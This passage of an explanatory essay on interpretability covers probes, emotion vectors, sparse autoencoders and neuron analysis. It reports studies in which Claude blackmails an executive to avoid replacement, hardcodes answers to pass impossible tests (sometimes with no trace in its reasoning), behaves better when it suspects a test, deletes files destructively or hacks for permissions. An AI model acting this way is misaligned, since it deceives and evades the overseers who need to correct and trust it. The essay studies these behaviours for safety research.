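score(h) = (h · v) ÷ |v|

Take the mortgage applications again, with only three numbers in each activation:

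| Applicant | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | (4, 3, 2) | 4.0 |
| Woman | (6, 1, 4) | 6.8 |
| Man | (1, 4, 0) | 0.6 |
| Man | (3, 0, −2) | 0.2 |

The women's activations average (5, 2, 3) and the men's (2, 2, −1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which also represented "this applicant is a woman" in the earlier example. The scores average 5.4 for women and 0.4 for men, so the midpoint, 2.9, is a reasonable threshold. The probe classifies a new applicant with the activation (2, 1, 3) as a woman, because the score is 3.6, and one with (4, 5, −3) as a man, because the score is 0.

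Logistic regression, the other common recipe, produces a probability:

P(woman) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until the correct labels get high probabilities. If training produced *w* = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and *b* = −2.9, the probe would give the first new applicant a 67% probability of being a woman and the second 5%. Training would usually produce a different direction, because it rewards anything that separates the two groups, including a number that differs between them by chance. The difference of means is calculated without considering how well the groups separate, and it is a standard way to make directions for steering.

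Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it. The probe in the table has a perfect AUROC of 1, where guessing would give 0.5.

### Why a probe should be simple

If a model's activations still contain every word of a prompt, a large enough classifier could learn to solve a sum in the prompt by itself, so its success would not show whether the model had solved the sum.

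Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this danger. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random. "Dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with this control task, so a probe can do well only by memorising the label for each word. They compared the two results:

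selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe, which only multiplies and adds, got 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real labels could easily have come from its greater ability to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points.

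A low selectivity score can mislead, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents selectivity as the answer to overly powerful probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the mistaken assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. Activations do contain the identity of each word, which determines the label in a control task.

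A control is most useful when it tests for a specific shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will work when copied into another run of the model. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they had learned more than position.

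### A probe that recognised exam questions

Developers want to know when a model recognises that they are testing it, because it might then behave better than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The usual probe for it compares questions from standard tests with messages from real users.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe like this on Llama 3.1 8B, and it almost never mislabelled those two kinds of text. Devbunova then had another model rewrite the users' messages in the format of test questions, such as multiple choice, while keeping what each user wanted. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. It also failed to identify any of a set of test items phrased as casual conversation. A new probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten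 messages and identified all the casual test items.

Even the second probe may have learned something other than "this is a test". All the users' messages, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chats, and the casual test items were opening lines from a set of dialogues, so the probe could have separated the two by their source. Neither probe flagged any prompts from two well-known sets of safety tests.

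A probe that finds the right concept doesn't show that the model uses it, because the probe is a separate classifier and the model's later layers may not use the same direction. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded prompts until models did worse than chance at telling tests from ordinary use, but probes could still separate the two with an AUROC above 0.98.

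*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six open models. Each probe was made from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. But a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model's output would mention being tested, and in most of the models a random direction predicted this about as well. Steering along the probe's direction still made models mention being tested more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. The strongest steering added a pattern as large as a typical activation, so the steering result calls for the same caution as the mortgage study.

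### How Anthropic made 171 emotion vectors

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published a much larger study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They began with a list of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as an athlete who fails to make the team, which produced more than 205,000 stories in total. They told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.

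The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. A vector is the difference between two averages:

v(desperate) = average for "desperate" stories − average across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. Another step removes the main patterns of variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, enough of them to account for half the variance in those dialogues. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

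A vector made from sad stories might respond only to sad vocabulary. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants more. They raised the dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg but kept the user equally cheerful. The early layers showed no clear difference, but in the later layers the "terrified" reading was higher for the dangerous dose, especially just before Claude's reply. In another test, a user said that their marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The later layers still differed between the two versions during the description of the party.

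The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the text at hand, so they may track the user's emotion at one moment and Claude's or a fictional character's at the next. To look for a lasting emotional state, the researchers also trained a logistic regression probe on dialogues in which characters felt one of 15 emotions but often hid it or talked about something else. They wrote five kinds of dialogue, and on new examples of four of them the probe was right 71% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. High accuracy on held-out examples is weak evidence that a probe detects the intended concept if those examples were produced the same way as the training data.

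The original vectors did much better outside the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important came near the top, and helping to defraud elderly people came near the bottom. An activity's score correlated with its "blissful" reading at 0.71 and with its "hostile" reading at −0.74. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlations closely predicted the effects of steering (*r* = 0.85).

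### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the messages that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too readily to blackmail anyone.

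In another set of tests, Claude had to write code that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. It could admit that it couldn't do the task, or it could cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the code.

The researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting 5% of the average size of its activations, far less than in the mortgage study. These are the rates for one version of the blackmail scenario and for the adding task:

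| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

They also tried twice the strength on seven of the impossible coding tasks. Cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" subtracted to about 70% with it added. It fell from about 65% with "calm" subtracted to about 10% with "calm" added.

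Some emotions had more complicated effects. A little anger raised the rate of blackmail, but strong anger lowered it, because Alex told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common, and in those runs the model expressed few moral reservations. Adding "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so the effect didn't depend only on whether the emotion was positive or negative.

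Adding "loving" also had a downside. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude politely suggested coincidence, but with "loving" added, it encouraged the belief and called the paintings a gift. Subtracting positive emotions made Claude flatter users less but also made it harsher.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) repeated the basic idea on nine open models, the largest with three billion weights. Steering moved the readings in the expected direction in every model, but the size of the change ranged from less than 20 to more than 7,000. The paper attributes much of that spread to differences in the shape of the models' activations, so readings can't be compared between models.

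### Cheating in a composed tone

In the adding task, Claude had a ten-thousandth of a second to add up 100,000 numbers. In one run without steering, it found that Python's built-in function took about five times that long, tried some alternatives, and reported that the limit was probably too strict.

With "desperate" added, Claude noticed that most of the test lists went up in equal steps. It wrote a program that checks at most ten numbers for this pattern and, if they fit, works out the total from a formula. The program passes the tests but gives wrong answers for any list that breaks the pattern after the numbers it checks. Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear sign of desperation or any other emotion in what Claude wrote. When they subtracted "calm" instead, Claude cheated in much the same way, but its text was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and it asked outright whether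 it was supposed to cheat.

Somebody monitoring the written reasoning would have had an obvious warning in one case and none in the other. This is good evidence that an internal state can change a model's behaviour without showing in its text. We can't infer from it how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers induced the state. In a run without steering, the "desperate" reading rose as Claude's attempts failed and dropped when the workaround passed, but Claude also complained in writing that the time limit was unreasonably strict.

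Anthropic's summary of the study for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, suggests monitoring such readings as an early warning. A model might become "desperate" in many kinds of situations, so one probe could cover behaviours that nobody had thought to list as forbidden. Its value would depend on how often it raised false alarms.

### Representing an emotion and feeling one

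Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on people's emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply subjective experience, and they leave open whether a language model could have any.

They also list several differences from human emotion. Claude has no heartbeat or hormones. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The same vectors also represent the emotions of Claude, the user and characters in a story, with no special version for Claude's own. (The researchers acknowledge that their methods could have missed a lasting state or one specific to Claude.)

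These representations seem to come mostly from pretraining on human text. Comparing an AI to an actor who plays a killer is therefore apt, but less reassuring than it sounds. Claude does its work by playing the part of an assistant, so it would still write the blackmail email if the part called for desperation.

### Peaceful vectors and deleted files

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply the same kind of subtraction to personality traits. Researchers prompt a model to adopt different personalities, such as a cautious or an analytical one, and compare the activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports experiments with persona and emotion vectors.

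The experiments studied destructive actions during programming work, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked the model to delete. Anthropic's researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them many times. Steering the model toward "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical", or toward negative emotions such as frustration, made it stop to think more often and take fewer destructive actions. Steering it toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, readings for positive emotions also tended to be higher before a destructive action.

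This differs from the results for Sonnet 4.5, in which calm prevented both blackmail and cheating, but the two studies don't contradict each other because they used different models, tasks and exact emotions. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think. If so, calm would reduce misbehavior caused by panic but increase misbehavior caused by carelessness.

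### Whether Mythos Preview knew it was in a test

Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. They took the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that present a situation as a test and on prompts that describe the same situation without calling it a test. This should avoid the worst of the problem with formats.

Anthropic calls this probe "somewhat noisy" and does not report how often it fired. It says the probe's scores agreed only weakly with those of another method, in which a model translates activations into sentences. The published rates come from that second method. In simulated conversations designed to tempt the tested model into misbehaving, 7.6% of its turns showed signs of evaluation awareness, usually not mentioned in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In transcripts of Anthropic's own programming work, the rate was about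 0.3% (seven of roughly 2,700 turns).

Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both methods flagged. In one, a simulated credit union customer hinted at suicidal thoughts. In its written reasoning, Mythos Preview treated the customer as a person in distress, but the translated activations described a safety test. The model offered details of a crisis line, which was the right response whether or not the customer was real.

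To find out whether such awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic subtracted three directions from an early version of the model during similar tests. The directions represented recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, the researchers steered with irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

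Subtracting the three directions made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it increased most. The model also became slightly more deceptive, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with this steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

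The obvious interpretation is that the model behaves somewhat better when it suspects a test. But situations that look like tests often look suspicious in other ways, so the directions may also contain some general wariness, and subtracting that would also make a model more willing to help a criminal. The train directions show that the effect doesn't come from steering as such, but this result is consistent with both explanations.

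The question has since become more pressing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached Anthropic's cutoff for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. Those figures come from a newer method, so they aren't comparable with the 7.6%. cheema complains that Anthropic has said little or nothing about how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

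### Concepts without a word

Nobody could make an ordinary probe for the texture in the imaginary biopsy program, because people can't see the texture and so can't sort the scans by whether they have it. Running more probes can't rule out that a model also relies on concepts like this one.

The recipe also produces one vector per word, whatever the model contains. It would have produced 171 vectors from 171 words even if Sonnet 4.5 distinguished only 20 emotions, or 2,000. Suppose a model has one direction, (1, 0), for the fear of being harmed and another, (0, 1), for the fear of doing harm. If stories about fear contain equal amounts of each, their average is (0.5, 0.5). If neutral stories average (0, 0), the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71), and both fears score 0.71. Steering along that direction would strengthen both, and the experimenter couldn't tell which had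 changed the model's behaviour.

Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar in their emotion study when they made separate vectors for each speaker in a dialogue. Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along almost unrelated directions, though English uses the same word for both. When the speakers swap turns, the directions swap with them, so the model sorts emotions by whose turn it is, while we would sort them by person. The researchers found this only because they had thought to build the vectors separately.

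"Evaluation awareness" may also cover several distinct properties. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of it across their models, including how well a model detects a test and how much the framing of a request changes its safety behaviour. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was significant.

Researchers can depend less on human concepts by taking the labels from what the model does, as Schut and colleagues did with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred. This method can find a direction for something no player has thought of, but it doesn't explain what the direction means. Sparse autoencoders don't use labels at all.

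A developer who only wants to prevent blackmail may not need the model's own categories. Doctors can predict a lot from a fever, even though hundreds of illnesses cause one. "Desperate" may be just as crude a description of what happens inside Claude, but researchers still used it to find a direction that moved the rate of blackmail from 0% to 72%. For the 35 emotions in the preference study, readings alone roughly predicted the effects of steering.

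That reply is convincing for situations similar to those where someone has measured the effect, but much weaker for new ones, because a word's ordinary meaning is an unreliable guide to what its vector will do. Anyone who had learned from Sonnet 4.5 that calm makes a model safer would have guessed wrong about Mythos Preview and the deleted files. A crude category also fails when the things it groups together occur separately, as they did when Devbunova put ordinary requests into the format of an exam.

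## Finding a model's features without naming them first

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought of and collected examples for. Researchers can instead record a model's activations on millions of unlabeled passages and search them for recurring patterns. Suppose Gemma 3 had a direction for mortgage applicants who rent from a relative. An auditor probably wouldn't build a probe for that, but the pattern would be in the activations every time such an applicant came up.

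Searching for features without labels requires some other assumption. The usual one is that each activation is a sum of a few features from a very large set. This fits the superposition hypothesis, because overlapping features can share space only if few of them are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that uses this assumption to learn a large dictionary of features and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them.

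### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a longer list *f*, which gives the strength of every feature in the dictionary. The decoder uses *f* to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

*W_enc* and *W_dec* are grids of weights, *b* and *b_enc* are lists of offsets, and ReLU sets negatives to zero as before. Each column of *W_dec* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss with two parts:

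loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. Designers usually fix every direction at length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The three overlapping directions from the earlier example show what the charge is for:

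A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a model uses these three features one at a time, and the experimenter knows nothing about them. One recorded activation is (−1, 1.73). If the SAE has learned the right directions and its offsets are zero, the encoder takes the dot product with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU leaves (0, 2, 0). The decoder multiplies B by 2 and recovers the original activation, apart from rounding. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

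Another dictionary might contain the directions right, left, up and down. It could also rebuild the activation perfectly, from 1 unit of left and 1.73 units of up, but its loss would be 0.1 × 2.73 = 0.27. Training prefers A, B and C because the model's own features rebuild its activations from fewer units in total, which reduces the penalty of 0.1 per unit. Without that penalty, training would have no reason to prefer them, since both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly.

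The penalty on feature strength also makes the SAE slightly understate the strength of every feature. For example, lowering the strength of B from 2 to 1.95 raises the error by 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training pushes the SAE toward the lower value. Many newer designs avoid this by limiting how many features can be active instead of penalizing their strength.

The SAE's output here is "feature 2, strength 2". It has found a direction, but not what the direction means.

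### Bridges, boroughs and base64

In October 2023, Anthropic published the result that made SAEs popular. Its researchers trained them on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, then had a rater score the model's neurons and the SAEs' features for interpretability on a scale that went up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented.

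Researchers who don't choose the concepts first can find features that hardly anybody would have thought to train a probe for. One example involves base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits that look like gibberish. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, while a larger dictionary had three, one of which responded to base64 strings that decode into ordinary text.

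In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature was active when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned in any of several languages or shown in a photo. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model said it was the bridge. They also found features for security flaws in code, flattery and deception, which attracted people who hoped to use SAEs for safety.

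Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Yet roughly two-thirds of the dictionary's 34 million features were dead, meaning they were almost never active.

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the mood as high in 2023 but confused and miserable in 2024 and 2025. Several problems had come up by then.

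### Dictionaries that disagree

The three base64 features are an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a larger dictionary can capture finer distinctions. But the number of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, so we can't use an SAE to count a model's concepts.

Absorption is worse, because it makes a feature unreliable without any sign that it has done so. David Chanin and colleagues studied it in 2024 using spelling, where every answer is easy to check. An SAE's feature for words that start with S might activate on many of them but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" already encodes the first letter.

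Absorption happens because training penalizes an SAE for the total strength of the features it uses. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An SAE that uses a separate feature for each has a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a strength of 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can always use this lower-strength version. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of SAEs, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it. An alarm based on a "dangerous chemical" feature could therefore miss a chemical common enough to have its own feature.

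Dictionaries also vary by chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random numbers that training started from. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features turned up in all the runs. The other 70% might be accidents, or they might be real features that each dictionary happens to catch only some of the time. Either way, nobody should treat one dictionary as the model's own list of concepts. (SAEs trained on networks with random weights also produce readable features, which raises the further question of how much a readable feature proves.)

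No dictionary captures all of an activation. To measure how much the missing part matters, researchers can replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the later layers on it. Lucius Bushnaq, then at Apollo Research, estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that doing this with one SAE at one layer usually made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the damage on a misleading scale. Raising a model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, though both are increases of 0.5.

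### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a practical test of detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The team held back some kinds of jailbreak to see how well each detector worked on unfamiliar ones.

There was good reason to expect SAEs to outperform ordinary probes. An ordinary probe can rely on any accidental difference between two sets of examples, as the one that recognised exam formats did. A detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do this, so it should work better on new examples.

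Instead, an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit even its training examples. A detector that combined about 20 features worked well on familiar kinds of message but distinctly worse on new ones. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, that probe also did worse on new kinds of message, so the SAE had lost some of the information the task required. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

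Other comparisons had similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a different method, reports in its literature review that methods trained on labels often outperform SAEs.

DeepMind's test gave the probe the labels it needs, though, and SAEs are meant for cases where nobody has labels. A probe is the better choice for someone who already knows they want to detect harmful requests. The result is much weaker evidence about whether an SAE can suggest something new to look for. The test on reconstructions is a more serious problem for SAEs, because an SAE can't reveal a concept that is missing from its dictionary.

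### Where the names come from

An SAE identifies its features only by number, so somebody has to interpret them. Researchers usually collect the passages where a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. With millions of features, they give this job to language models. One model reads the passages and writes a description. A second model is given only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of some new text. Researchers judge the description by how close the predictions are to the real values.

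Describing a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly works poorly if those passages aren't typical. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God". On closer inspection, such a feature might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. A description that fits the top twenty passages can be wrong about most of the others.

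A more basic difficulty is that the person or model reading the examples can only suggest ideas it already has. A comment on the post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is looking at a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction has an exact meaning, but this researcher won't recognise it from a few examples. The commenter adds that people might not always recognise one another's concepts on sight either. A physicist could help with entropy, but not with a concept that no person has.

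The imaginary biopsy program responds to a texture radiologists can't see. An SAE might well give that texture its own feature, which a probe could never do. But a radiologist shown the twenty scans with the highest readings would see nothing in common between them, and might reasonably assume the feature was one of the many accidents in the dictionary. Using a language model to label the feature wouldn't help much, since it learned to describe things from what people have written.

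Grading SAEs by how well their features can be described makes this bias stronger, because it favors dictionaries full of features that are easy to describe. The method finds its directions without human concepts, but people use those concepts to decide which directions to keep and what to call them.

### Suppressing "security risk"

A good description of when a feature is active can still mislead people about what it does. Anthropic describes a case in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. While testing the model, researchers used an SAE to study overly aggressive actions, in which the model tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the active features included ones for security risks, unsafe patterns in code and persistence after failure.

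Turning down the "security risk" and "unsafe code" features made the model more aggressive rather than safer. The model was probably using these features to recognise dangerous actions and avoid them, so suppressing the features weakened that restraint.

The labels may have accurately described the text that activated the features, but they didn't show whether the later layers treated a security risk as something to avoid or to exploit. An engineer needs to know that before changing anything. A monitor that counted every "security risk" reading as a bad sign would also have raised alarms when the model was being careful.

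Researchers can partly get around this by describing a component by its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this for individual neurons. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated subjects, and an automatically generated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

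### The car, the cat and the letter V

The John neuron is part of a larger argument about whether researchers needed SAEs. They adopted SAEs because neurons looked unreadable, and the usual explanation was superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong.

Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. He worked at OpenAI on an early image classifier called InceptionV1, which contained the well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so nothing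 was being stored. He knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

Cammarata also found a simpler explanation for the cat and the car. The neuron was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

The retrained models are better evidence than any single neuron. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the original neurons had mixed features because the network was too small, the same number of neurons should have mixed them again.

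Cammarata then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron, but he found that neurons in smaller networks stood for broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it extends to related things, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These inputs might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but following its training would explain each step.

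No person has a category that contains both the letters "iy" and home improvement, so this one is relevant to the debate about alien concepts. But people can understand how it came about, which makes it much less alarming than a category with no explanation.

The earlier paper *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the same classifier, where some neurons detect curves at particular angles, with gaps between the angles. The SAEs found extra curve detectors that filled the gaps, and split some neurons with several meanings into simpler features. Looking at neurons one at a time had missed these features. This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's retraining results, which are mostly about late layers. A curve at an angle between those two neurons detect could also activate both of them a little, which would be an ordinary combination rather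 than unrelated features sharing space.

### Neurons with several meanings but no superposition

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, are not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible explanations. The features might be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons, the network might not represent them as directions, or it might have no separate features and build its representations out of parts.

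A neuron can respond to more than one feature even without superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and represents "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features. But the dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons. An SAE could find the two directions even though there is no superposition to undo.

A model with clean neurons could also have superposition elsewhere. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that trained transformers probably use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise, and partly because the residual stream has a much greater need to save space. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write into lists a few thousand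 numbers long, so they can't all write in directions at right angles to each other, however readable each neuron is.

If Linsefors is right, the two sides of the debate are partly talking about different parts of the network. Cammarata's evidence would be a good reason to read the MLPs through their neurons, but not to stop looking for overlapping features in the residual stream, where Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

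### An audit of neurons in language models

Image classifiers are much simpler than chatbots, so the more important part of Cammarata's essay is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model. Neurons in models like this can push the residual stream in either of two opposite directions, depending on whether their value is positive or negative. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts them separately. The preliminary results are:

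| What a pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Three years earlier, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definition of "interpretable" have changed since, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

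The new figures depend heavily on the definition. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an auditor will see one job if they ignore weak activity and several related jobs if they include it. Cammarata admits this and says the percentages are only a rough guide. He also found that his tool had exaggerated the number of unrelated jobs because it used only the words before a given point. For example, the *Titanic* neuron was often active because the next word would be "boat".

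Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with a technical paper in November (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than their others. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

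They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, then tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a model used a description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "sport" would exclude most random passages. In the second, harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the third, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

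The last two tests check much more than whether a label sounds right. They are still biased towards neurons' strongest activations, where Tigges and colleagues find the clearest meanings and the largest effects. They would mostly miss a concept that a model spreads across many weak activations.

Shone and Dunlap provide some independent support. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also confirmed that facts are spread across neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented things related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them.

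### Two hundred neurons or 286,000

Cammarata was not the first to go back to neurons. Arora and colleagues, who work at Transluce, a research lab, and at Stanford, had already questioned whether SAE features make smaller circuits. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the agreement between subjects and verbs, such as whether "are" or "is" should follow "The parents". To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, they replaced every component outside it with its average value and calculated

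share explained = (score of the circuit − score with everything replaced) ÷ (score of the full model − score with everything replaced)

Here the score is how strongly the model prefers the right verb. If the full model scores 5, the circuit scores 4.6 and the model with everything replaced scores 1, the circuit explains (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 90%. The reverse test replaced only the circuit, which should make the preference disappear.

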